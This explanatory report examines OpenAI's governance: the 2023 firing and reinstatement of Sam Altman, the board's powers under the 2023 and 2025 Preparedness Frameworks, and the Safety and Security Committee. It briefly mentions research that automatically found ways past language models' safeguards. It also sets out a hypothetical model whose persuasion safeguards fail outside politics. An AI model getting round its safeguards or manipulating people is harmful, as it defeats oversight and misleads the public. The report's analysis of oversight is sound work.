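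Altman responded in general terms at the trial. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", spoke of "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to the television station KVIA. He has elsewhere attributed some of the criticism to his habit of avoiding conflict. The later board has mostly declined to argue over particular incidents. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said in 2024 he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues", as Silicon UK reported, and pointed to WilmerHale's review.

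### Safety complaints and management complaints

McCauley's deposition is the closest thing to a list of reasons for the dismissal. Musk's lawyer asked her about six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed. Because the lawyer chose the wording, her answers are better evidence of what troubled the directors than of exactly what happened. The table adds two complaints from the testimony of Toner, Sutskever and Murati.

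| Complaint about Altman | What it rests on | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Said that three GPT-4 features had approval | Toner's memory of the meeting and of documents she requested | A safety review |
| Did not disclose the India test | An employee's tip to McCauley; Microsoft later confirmed the test | A safety review |
| Said that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review | Murati's first-hand testimony; the directors saw her screenshots | A safety review |
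| Launched ChatGPT without notice | First-hand memories of Toner and Zilis; Altman does not deny it | Notice of a release |
| Obstructed the search for an AI safety director | First-hand memories of Toner and McCauley | The board's expertise |
| Misreported McCauley's view of Toner | McCauley's first-hand denial; hearsay on Altman's words | Control of the board |
| Did not disclose owning the Startup Fund | Toner's memory of emails; OpenAI confirms the ownership | A conflict of interest |
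| Set executives against one another | Murati's first-hand testimony; Sutskever's, partly second-hand | Management |

Only three of the eight involve safety reviews, and those three are about whether Altman told the truth about a review. The directors did not claim in any of them to have found that a model was too dangerous to release. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

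Safety was more than a side issue. McCauley testified that OpenAI's unusual structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. If almost everything a board knows about safety comes through one person, doubts about that person's honesty are also doubts about safety. These doubts gave the directors a reason to look harder at OpenAI's models, but no information about what they would find.

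### What the directors could not judge

Even if everyone had accepted their authority to stop the release of GPT-4 Turbo in early November 2023, the independent directors would have needed three things to decide for themselves whether it was safe: test results for the model and its predecessor, someone who could judge the quality of the tests, and a way to check the answers without relying on the managers who wanted to launch. There is no public sign that they had any of these. Sutskever, the obvious person to ask, did not know whether the model had been through the Deployment Safety Board.

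The board was no better able to judge issues that developed slowly. Leike had told its members that safety came third, but they would have needed regular figures on how OpenAI divided its researchers and computing power to tell whether he was right. They would also have needed the joint body's full record to know whether the three bad reports about reviews were exceptions, because they had found those errors by luck and could not estimate how many they had missed.

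The directors bear some responsibility for this. They could have asked for access to GPT-4, as the director who spoke to Labenz recognised, and tried to hire a technical adviser. Sutskever testified that the dismissal was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters, and inexperience may also explain why the directors didn't demand regular reports earlier.

But a formal demand over Altman's objection would presumably have needed a majority. Once the board had shrunk to six, the three independent directors needed one more vote, and Sutskever's was the one they could hope to win. They had it by November 2023 and used it to dismiss Altman. His dismissal removed a source they distrusted but gave them no new information about the models.

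## Why was the firing reversed within five days?

OpenAI's directors reinstated Altman because nearly all of the company's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board had full legal power to dismiss him, and nobody could overrule it. But if it had refused to reinstate him, it would probably have been left with a company with almost no staff. The directors also handled the dismissal badly, so the outcome may have been partly their own fault.

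### 16 to 22 November 2023

D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, as Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026) reported. They voted on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The bylaws let them remove a fellow director by written consent, without a meeting or warning.

The board announced its decision on Friday 17 November in a statement on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2023). It wrote that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though it expected him to stay at the company. Brockman resigned soon afterwards, and several senior researchers left the same day. Microsoft had one minute's notice, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023),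 and other investors found out from social media.

The company's executives soon opposed the directors. At one meeting, Murati and others gave them 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that the executives also argued that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent.

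According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

On Sunday 19 November Altman came to the office to negotiate. He reportedly wanted the board to resign and absolve him of wrongdoing (VentureBeat, *OpenAI board names Emmett Shear interim CEO as Altman reinstatement attempt fails*). The board instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the company's third chief executive in three days. In a memo to staff that night, all four directors still called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

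Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research unit at the company. On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to join them unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," they wrote, as quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

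The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman, and he returned the next day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and the new directors promised an independent review. Altman and Taylor set out these terms to staff a week later in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

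These terms were better for the old board than the ones Altman had reportedly demanded on Sunday. But by March 2024, he had regained his board seat and the new board had declared its full confidence in him.

### What the directors could not control

Neither OpenAI's investors nor its staff could vote the directors out, but they could make the company worthless to the nonprofit. Much of the company's value lay in a few hundred people who knew how to build the models, and the directors could not stop them from resigning.

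OpenAI's staff could more easily carry out their threat of mass resignation because Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire them, The American Bazaar reported. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so the staff could have continued much the same work there. Nadella told the jury that if OpenAI had imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

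Many employees had money at stake too. Tech.co's *Why Was Sam Altman Fired*, citing The Information, noted that the crisis put at risk an upcoming sale of employees' shares to investors, which valued the company at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that venture capital firms stood to lose their whole investment and that one of them had helped draft the staff letter. The signatures don't show how many people signed out of loyalty to Altman and how many signed to protect their shares.

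Toner's remark about destroying the company angered the staff, who quoted a version of it in their letter, but it was a defensible reading of OpenAI's structure. A nonprofit does not have to preserve a subsidiary that is working against its mission. But destroying the company would have moved the work to Microsoft, which answers to its shareholders, and the nonprofit's board would have had no say over it.

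Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed the letter because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, according to a trial report on Sarkariforms. She thought Microsoft was even less likely to be devoted to AI safety. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that for him the answer in November 2023 was "definitely 'No'".

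Firing the chief executive was the board decision that staff were most willing to fight. The board would probably meet less resistance if it held back one model, since few people would resign over a delayed launch.

### Would better preparation have helped?

Another explanation is that the board lost because it gave no reasons and had no plan. In their Sunday memo the directors wrote that Altman had "lost the trust of the board of directors" but cited no incidents. Nadella, who called the episode "amateur city", could not get clear answers from them either. Piedmont Exedra reported McCauley's testimony that the directors were hearing at the time that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Sutskever had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way".

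The directors had not secured a successor. The employees complained in their letter that the board had replaced Murati, but The Verge Today reported that she had apparently told the board she did not want the interim post. Shear, who took it, wrote on his first day that the process had clearly been "handled very badly".

But lack of information cannot explain why Sutskever changed sides. He had written the 52-page memo, knew the case against Altman as well as anyone, and believed it, yet he signed the letter and voted for reinstatement. According to CTech, he testified that he had feared OpenAI would not survive otherwise. Campbell's reason for signing did not depend on the merits of the dismissal either.

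The board's poor preparation probably explains why the revolt was so fast and nearly unanimous. With a detailed public account and a willing successor, the board might have kept enough staff to hold out for weeks, but it would still have faced Microsoft's offer and the threat to the share sale. Consulting Microsoft or the investors beforehand might have helped, but any of them could have warned Altman. The board's dependence on its staff and Microsoft therefore seems the more important cause of the reversal.

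### Was safety the reason?

In its public statement, the board attributed Altman's dismissal to a lack of candour, and in the Sunday memo the directors wrote that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They never cited a dangerous model as a reason. Shear, who checked the reasons before he took the job, wrote in a post reproduced in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety".

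Some readers inferred from the word "specific" that there had been a more general disagreement. Shear later said in an interview that he saw no significant difference between Altman's and the directors' views on how dangerous AI was or how soon it would arrive. This was only his opinion, since he had no part in the decision.

The later testimony supports a less direct link. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". On the stand, he broadened this to "not conducive to any grand goal", Reuters reported. McCauley testified that doubts were growing about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

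Distrust of Altman was therefore a safety reason for firing him only in a broad sense, and the board would have found it hard to explain to 770 employees over a weekend.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee of the board to oversee the promised review, and on 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete.

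WilmerHale found that the loss of trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the speed of development or OpenAI's finances. The old board expected the decision to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. The directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. WilmerHale concluded that the board acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

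The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate his dismissal leaves open whether the dismissal was justified, since a board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. WilmerHale also concluded that the statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons. This confirms that the directors acted over concerns about Altman's candour, but OpenAI's summary does not address whether they were right about him.

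OpenAI published this summary but not the full findings, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check what the lawyers concluded about the disputed statements on safety reviews. Altman has recalled that the new directors received oral briefings on the details, but someone else involved disputes his account.

The committee was also in an awkward position because Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and they were examining a dismissal that the board had already reversed. The employees had named Taylor in their letter as a suitable director. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two directors' independence, though he was too removed from the investigation to judge it.

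Toner and McCauley accused Altman in *The Economist* in May 2024 of working against board oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had rejected the idea that safety concerns made his removal necessary, and that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

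This reply did not address Toner's main accusation, that Altman had been dishonest with the board. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, pointed out that the finding Taylor and Summers cited was about investors, customers and business partners, not the board. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected that Taylor and Summers were attacking a strawman, because the old board had never claimed to be acting on an immediate safety issue. Their own experience of Altman is some evidence in his favour, but it is weak evidence about how he had treated their predecessors, because he had good reason to be careful with the directors who were reviewing his conduct.

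### The board in December 2023 and March 2024

| Director | Background | Early November 2023 | December 2023 | After 8 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI chief executive | Yes | No | Yes |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI president | Yes | No | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI chief scientist | Yes | No | No |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher | Yes | No | No |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | No | No |
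| Adam D'Angelo | Quora chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bret Taylor | Former Salesforce executive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Larry Summers | Economist | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | No | No | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony general counsel | No | No | Yes |
| Fidji Simo | Instacart chief executive | No | No | Yes |

Taylor had told staff in November 2023 that the new board's experience would range "from technology to safety to policy". By March 2024, however, the board had lost OpenAI's chief scientist and a full-time researcher on AI policy, and none of the five newcomers was known for work on AI safety. Campbell testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

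The newcomers knew how to run and oversee large organisations, which the old board arguably did not. They would probably insist on regular reports and prepare more carefully before a confrontation. In March they adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, and set up a committee on mission and strategy. But Altman was now the only director who worked at OpenAI. If he and the safety staff disagreed about a model, the other directors would probably need outside help to judge who was right.

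## What did the 2023 framework let the board reverse?

The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published less than four weeks after Altman's return, let the board reverse decisions the company's leadership made under it. The directors would also get monthly reports on the models, something their predecessors apparently never had. But OpenAI did not require any release to wait for the board, and the April 2025 version dropped most of the promised reporting.

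### From the testers to the board

The process started with the Preparedness team, which tested the models. Catherine Thorbecke of CNN reported in *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* that Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team at the time. The team kept a Scorecard of the models' risk ratings, looked for new kinds of risk and forecast when models might reach higher ratings. Every month it had to send the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI Leadership and the board a report with a summary of this work and suggested protective measures.

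This report was probably the most useful thing the directors gained. It came from the people who had tested the models, without passing through the chief executive, so directors could compare the test results with what Leadership later decided. But Leadership may have been able to change how often the report came without anyone else's agreement, because OpenAI gave that power to the advisory group's chair, Leadership "and/or" the board.

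If the team thought a rating should change, it made a case for the change and included its evidence. The advisory group assessed the case. The group's chair then forwarded it to Leadership with draft next steps and the reasons for them, and shared it with the board.

Leadership appointed the group's members and its chair, who made any final decisions the group needed. Membership rotated every year, but Leadership could reappoint members. A chief executive could therefore choose who advised him on whether to hold back his own products. OpenAI promised to consult the board on these appointments, and the board could arguably have reversed a bad one like any other Leadership decision. The group was also instructed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" without compromising safety, and to treat a pause as a last resort.

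Leadership made the final decision and could do so without the group, which OpenAI specified had no power to "filibuster". This rule seems reasonable, since an advisory body shouldn't be able to block a decision by never finishing its advice. But the group's chair sent each case to the board, so if Leadership bypassed the group, nobody in particular was responsible for telling the directors.

The directors would then have depended on two broader promises. OpenAI said they would receive "appropriate documentation" without "needing to proactively ask", and that they would be able to see reports and decisions, with redactions where OpenAI kept research secret internally. It did not say who would judge which documents were appropriate, or whether the redactions applied to directors as well as staff.

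The framework also had a fast track for severe risks that developed quickly. The Preparedness team could ask the advisory group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair was supposed to coordinate an immediate reaction with Leadership. There was no equivalent step for the board. This would matter if Leadership used the urgency to settle on a weak response before the directors had read anything. It may not matter much when everyone inside the company wants to be careful, as in OpenAI's example, where staff forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months and the chief executive agrees to stop training it until safeguards are in place.

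### What the directors could overturn

The board could require reports, review decisions and, where necessary, "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Directors could therefore cancel a launch, order more tests or require a smaller release to trusted customers. They could also ask for independent auditors to check the Scorecard, which would have been valuable to a board without AI safety experts.

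OpenAI did not limit the power to decisions that broke the framework's rules. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that the board could hold back a model even if the company's leadership had deemed it safe. (The 2025 restructuring agreements later gave the board's safety committee a similar power in firmer terms.)

The directors could also reverse a decision to halt. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI treated decisions to proceed and to halt in the same way. A board that wanted revenue could in principle have overruled a cautious chief executive and ordered a release. If the model still scored High with safeguards, someone would first have had to change the rating or the rule. But changes to the framework went through the same process as other decisions, so Leadership could amend it,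 including the parts about the board, unless the directors reversed the amendment.

The framework probably added little to the directors' legal power, since they already had final authority over the company and could have ordered Altman to hold back a model without it. The explicit override helped in practice, and Mowshowitz welcomed it because it gave the board options other than firing the chief executive. The board can also use a power more easily if staff have heard about it in advance than if it first asserts that power during a dispute.

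### A late objection

OpenAI's example of a High rating is a model that could write content as persuasive as the work of "a country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. The table adapts this example to spring 2024, when the board had seven members, including Altman. The dates, the test of 10 May and the details of the safeguard are invented.

| Date | What happens | What reaches the board |
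|---|---|---|
| 1 April | The Preparedness team rates a new model High for persuasion without safeguards | The monthly report, with the test results |
| 10 April | The advisory group accepts the rating and proposes training the model to refuse political persuasion | A copy of the case, the proposed steps and the reasons |
| 15 April | Altman approves the plan | A record of the decision, with no deadline |
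| 1 May | The team reports that the safeguard brings the score down to Medium | The next monthly report |
| 10 May | A further test shows that the model still sways people on subjects other than politics, but staff leave the score at Medium | Possibly nothing until the June report |
| 20 May | OpenAI releases the model | No guaranteed notice |

Mowshowitz criticized OpenAI's sample Scorecard, arguing that refusing political requests was a weak safeguard because a model that did only that could still dangerously persuade people of many other things.

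In OpenAI's version, the directors decline to overrule the safeguards plan at the point equivalent to 15 April here, and they are not mentioned again before the launch. Nobody has tested the safeguards when the directors make this decision, so it is too early to judge whether they work.

If an employee tells a director on 19 May about the 10 May test, the model is still only on OpenAI's computers, and a reversal would prevent any harm to the public. The director needs to reach the other directors, explain a technical problem that the company's experts have already dismissed, and probably win three more votes. Leadership does not have to delay the launch while they talk. Her best option is to ask for a short postponement and an outside audit, because her colleagues could agree to that without deciding who is right about the test.

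If she hears a week after the release, the board can still order OpenAI to withdraw or restrict the model. OpenAI can cut off access through ChatGPT, although withdrawing the model from Microsoft's products might depend on the companies' contracts. But nobody can recall the messages already written with it, and if there was an election that week, people have already voted. The directors would also be taking away a product customers were using, so they would probably want stronger evidence than they would have needed on 19 May.

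A reversal achieves much less if OpenAI has published the model's weights. The board can have the files taken down and stop OpenAI from publishing a successor, but other people keep their copies and can retrain the model to stop refusing political requests. The High score from 1 April is then a better measure of the risk than the Medium score that justified the release. OpenAI partly dealt with this in the 2025 version by treating a release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and by having testers retrain such a model as an attacker might.

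The framework made reports visible to the board, so a director could find the 10 May result if she knew to look for it. The monthly report would reach her automatically, but it could be up to a month out of date.

### What OpenAI left out

Five omissions would have made a late objection harder:

- There was no waiting period between Leadership's decision and a release. Even a week's delay for models rated High without safeguards would have given the directors time to read the case, and it would have cost little as long as few models got that rating.
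- There was no voting rule. The board's ordinary rules presumably applied, but OpenAI did not specify whether one director could force a vote, or whether Altman could vote on reversing his own decision once he was a director again.
- There was no deadline for sending papers. Leadership could have complied with the promise of documentation by sending it on the morning of a launch.
- The board had no staff of its own. It could request an audit, but it had no technical adviser to tell it when it needed one or what the auditors should look for.
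- OpenAI did not promise to publish a reversal. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a board that has examined every decision and agreed with it from a board that has examined none.

In OpenAI's defence, organisations normally put voting rules in their bylaws, and OpenAI called the 2023 framework a beta version. The directors could also have filled most of these gaps themselves, for example by ordering Leadership to give them a week's notice of every major release. If they did, they have not announced it. OpenAI filled none of the five gaps in the 2025 version, which it no longer called a beta.

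### Would it have helped in November 2023?

To use a right to reverse decisions, a board needs information, then a majority, and then the ability to withstand pressure from staff and investors who want the original decision restored. The previous month's crisis had shown how much that ability mattered.

The framework mainly gave the board information. Helen Toner had caught the misreported GPT-4 approvals only because she asked for the documents. Under the new rules, the advisory group's chair would have sent the board the documents in a comparable case. The directors still might not have heard about ChatGPT before its launch, because the monthly report covered risks and not release plans. They also relied on employees who worked, directly or indirectly, for Altman to be candid.

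The framework did nothing to make a board majority easier to reach, but the deal that ended the crisis had changed the number of votes needed. In December 2023, two of the three directors could presumably have outvoted the third. By March 2024, the board had seven members, including Altman, and a majority required four votes.

The framework did even less about resistance from staff and investors. Its closest measure was a plan for safety drills at least once a year, including ways to test the company's responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture". The advisory group would call the drills, and OpenAI did not mention directors as participants. A good test of the reversal right would have been a drill in which the board held back a popular model and the staff had to accept the decision.

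Even a dispute over a delayed launch could quickly become a dispute over who ran the company if Altman publicly opposed the delay. The directors had lost a dispute over control in November 2023, and the framework did not make them more likely to win another.

### How the press and safety researchers received it

News reports focused on the board. Bloomberg Law called the arrangement another sign that OpenAI was empowering its directors. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) described it as "veto power" over Altman, and Thorbecke wrote that the board had the "final say". She also discussed the announcement in the context of Altman's failed dismissal and reported critics' view that companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

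Mowshowitz worried that the framework contained no veto points. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a veto. The board could cancel a decision, but Mowshowitz meant that only Leadership had to agree before a risky model went ahead. He wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, Leadership and the board all to sign off on a potentially risky release, and each to have a "big red button" for emergencies. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against the launch but could not stop it.

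His proposal would let any of four groups block a product, which is the obvious objection to it. It might also have made the staff's judgement worse, since a chief executive who appoints an advisory group with a veto has a strong reason to appoint people who won't use it. Requiring the board's approval alone, and only for models rated High or Critical, would avoid most of this problem, because Leadership does not choose the directors.

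His questions about the override are still relevant. He asked how anyone could ensure that the directors would be "fully consulted and in the loop", that they would feel able to use the override, and that they would defer to Leadership by the right amount. He still thought the framework as a whole had exceeded expectations, if OpenAI honoured its spirit. In the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI: Preparedness framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) also thought it was too early to celebrate an unfinished document, but called its publication "a good day for AI safety".

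### The board's role in the April 2025 version

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote the Safety and Security Committee into the framework and rewrote the clauses on the board.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing decisions | The board | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Reversing decisions | The board, "where necessary" | The board, in the same words |
| Regular reports | Monthly, from the Preparedness team | None specified |
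| The advisory group's cases | The chair shares them with the board | Recommendations go to Leadership, with no copy to the board specified |
| Documents without asking | Promised | Not promised, though the committee can require reports |
| Appointing the advisory group | Leadership, after consulting the board | Leadership |
| Outside checks | The board can request audits of the Scorecard | OpenAI uses outside evaluators if it considers them warranted, and the board has no stated right to request them |
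| Acting without the advisory group | Leadership may | Leadership may |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | "Deprioritized" in favour of continuous testing |
| Changing the framework | The standard process, with the case shared with the board | The standard process, plus a review at least once a year |

The directors kept their full power to reverse decisions, but they are no longer guaranteed most of the information they would need to use it. The committee now has to ask for reports, and the old board's experience suggests that this is a bad arrangement.

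OpenAI listed twelve key changes at the back of the new version. One of them, to "clarify the governance process", covers the advisory group and Leadership. The list does not mention that the monthly report, the automatic documents and the consultation on appointments ended, so a reader would have to compare the two versions to notice.

One possible innocent explanation is that the committee receives the same papers, or better ones, under its own rules, and so sees more than the published text indicates. OpenAI also said it was releasing models more often than before, so a monthly report may have been too slow. But a notice to the committee before each major release would have solved that problem, and OpenAI did not add one.

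After Altman left the committee in September 2024, it could review his decisions without him. But under the framework, only the full board could reverse them, and Altman sat on the board. OpenAI did not require him to abstain.

Under the new version, the advisory group decides whether the framework covers a model when staff disagree. The 2023 version had no such rule, and one might have helped in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. However, OpenAI did not promise to tell the committee when the group decided that a model was exempt, and a wrong exemption is the kind of mistake directors would find hardest to discover.

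The persuasive model in the example would no longer go through this process unless it was also dangerous in another area. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the new criteria for severe harm and because the company believed many of the risks needed a society-wide response. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society had a part to play but found the argument "entirely unpersuasive". The directors could still stop such a model through their general authority over the company, but they would have no Capabilities Report on its persuasiveness to alert them.

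Outside reactions this time were mostly about testing and safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that some people praised the clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose) and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see an update. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered the new version clearly better but too vague about safeguards to be "much of a commitment". That vagueness affects the board too, because a director who wants to reverse a decision has a stronger argument if she can point to a specific rule that Leadership has broken.

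### The promised third version

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it needed a broader approach, with safeguards covering training as well as release, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. The announcement gave no date and did not mention the board. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 rules on the board still seem to apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 also refers readers to those rules for details of how the company governs releases.

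OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". When it rated Astra Critical in September 2026, it was still citing the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had not promised an update, and it did add safeguards for Astra outside the framework. But it made its first decisions about a Critical model under rules that did not guarantee the directors a report on it.

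## How did the board's safety committee begin, and why did Altman leave it?

The 2023 framework made the whole board responsible for reviewing preparedness decisions, and the board had no safety committee. In May 2024 the board created the Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman and could only make recommendations. In September 2024 the board gave it a say over model releases, and Altman left the committee. OpenAI did not explain his departure. The most likely reason is that the committee had just recommended independent governance of safety, which was hard to reconcile with having the chief executive as a member.

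### The committee of May 2024

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees were also members: Aleksander Madry (head of preparedness), Lilian Weng (safety systems), John Schulman (alignment science), Matt Knight (security) and Jakub Pachocki, who had just succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. OpenAI also said it would consult outside experts and named two, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. According to Bergen (2024), Joyce had been a homeland security adviser to Donald Trump, and Carlin had been a Justice Department official under Joe Biden. Joyce was already advising OpenAI on security.

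The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions". Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and developing OpenAI's processes and safeguards. The board would then review the committee's recommendations, and OpenAI would publish an update on the ones it adopted, so the public would not necessarily learn of any that the board rejected.

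The committee could only give advice and had no power to delay a model or overrule Altman. The full board kept its right under the Preparedness Framework to reverse decisions. OpenAI also disclosed that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. The committee was reviewing the company's safeguards while OpenAI was already building a model that would need them.

### Sutskever and Leike leave

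The announcement came at the end of a month that had hurt OpenAI's reputation on safety. The company released a new model, GPT-4o, on 13 May, and a former employee later described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, in a *Washington Post* report quoted by Warren and Trahan (2024). Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned that month. The team studied how to keep AI systems under human control if they became more intelligent than people. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024) reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team less than a year after creating it and moved some of its members to other groups.

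Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". He had emailed much the same complaint to board members the year before. He joined Anthropic on the day OpenAI announced the committee, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

OpenAI did not mention the resignations in its announcement, as Udayavani pointed out, but said it welcomed "a robust debate at this important moment". Given the timing, the committee was probably partly a response to the resignations.

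Some later reports, including ETCentric's *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee* (2024), went further and treated the committee as the Superalignment team's replacement. This is misleading because the team did technical research, and a board committee could at most have recommended that OpenAI pay for more of it.

### Reviewing their own work

IT Brew's *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) cited TechCrunch's description of the committee as a who's who of company insiders, and SiliconANGLE reported observers' concern that it might provide little or no independent oversight. Bergen counted six employees, including Altman, among the nine members. The other three, Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman, were outside directors, so "insiders" is a little unfair to them.

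Altman's membership was the most obvious problem, because he or his designee already made the final preparedness decisions, and he would now help advise the board on whether the process behind them was sound. Fortune noted that his oversight role might attract scrutiny given what Leike had said about the company's leadership.

The five staff members had a milder version of the same conflict. Each ran part of the work the committee was supposed to evaluate, and all worked for Altman. An employee who thought Altman was cutting corners would have had to report this to a committee that included him.

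There is a reasonable case for including Altman and staff on the committee. People who run safeguards know their weaknesses, and the committee would probably have learned less in its 90-day review without them. It could also only advise the full board, where Altman was the only employee. But the staff could have given evidence without being members, and Altman could have commented when the recommendations reached the board.

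### Nakasone and Kolter

On 13 June 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to the board and its safety committee (OpenAI, 2024). He had led the National Security Agency and was the longest-serving head of US Cyber Command, which he had helped to create. According to Vanderbilt University (2024), he was also the founding director of its Institute of National Defense.

Nakasone's expertise was in security. OpenAI wanted his help protecting its training computers, its customers' data and its model weights, and using AI to detect cyberattacks. He was well placed to ask whether a foreign government could steal a model or how much a model would help an attacker, but he was not known for work on whether AI systems do what their developers intend.

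Zico Kolter came closer to filling that gap. OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment on 8 August. He directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and much of his research was on robustness, meaning whether a model still behaves correctly when someone tampers with its input. OpenAI credited him with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. In 2023 his team showed that a computer could automatically search for ways past the safeguards of large language models.

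This last piece of work was especially relevant to the committee because managers who want to release a model with dangerous capabilities have to argue that its safeguards will hold, and Kolter had experience breaking other people's safeguards. He was also the first machine learning researcher on the board since Sutskever left it in November 2023. However, if the 90-day review was on schedule, less than three weeks of it remained when he joined.

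The committee still had no new powers. When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment, it again described the committee's job as making recommendations and again listed Altman as a member.

### What members of Congress asked for

Five US senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 with twelve questions about safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI planned to involve independent experts in its testing and governance, "such as in its safety and security committee", but did not ask for Altman to leave the committee.

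Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. NDTV reported that he told the senators OpenAI was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage", and that employees had ways to raise concerns. OpenAI appointed Kolter eight days later. His appointment fitted the senators' request for expertise, but OpenAI had probably approached him before their letter, because recruiting a director usually takes longer than the two and a half weeks between the two events.

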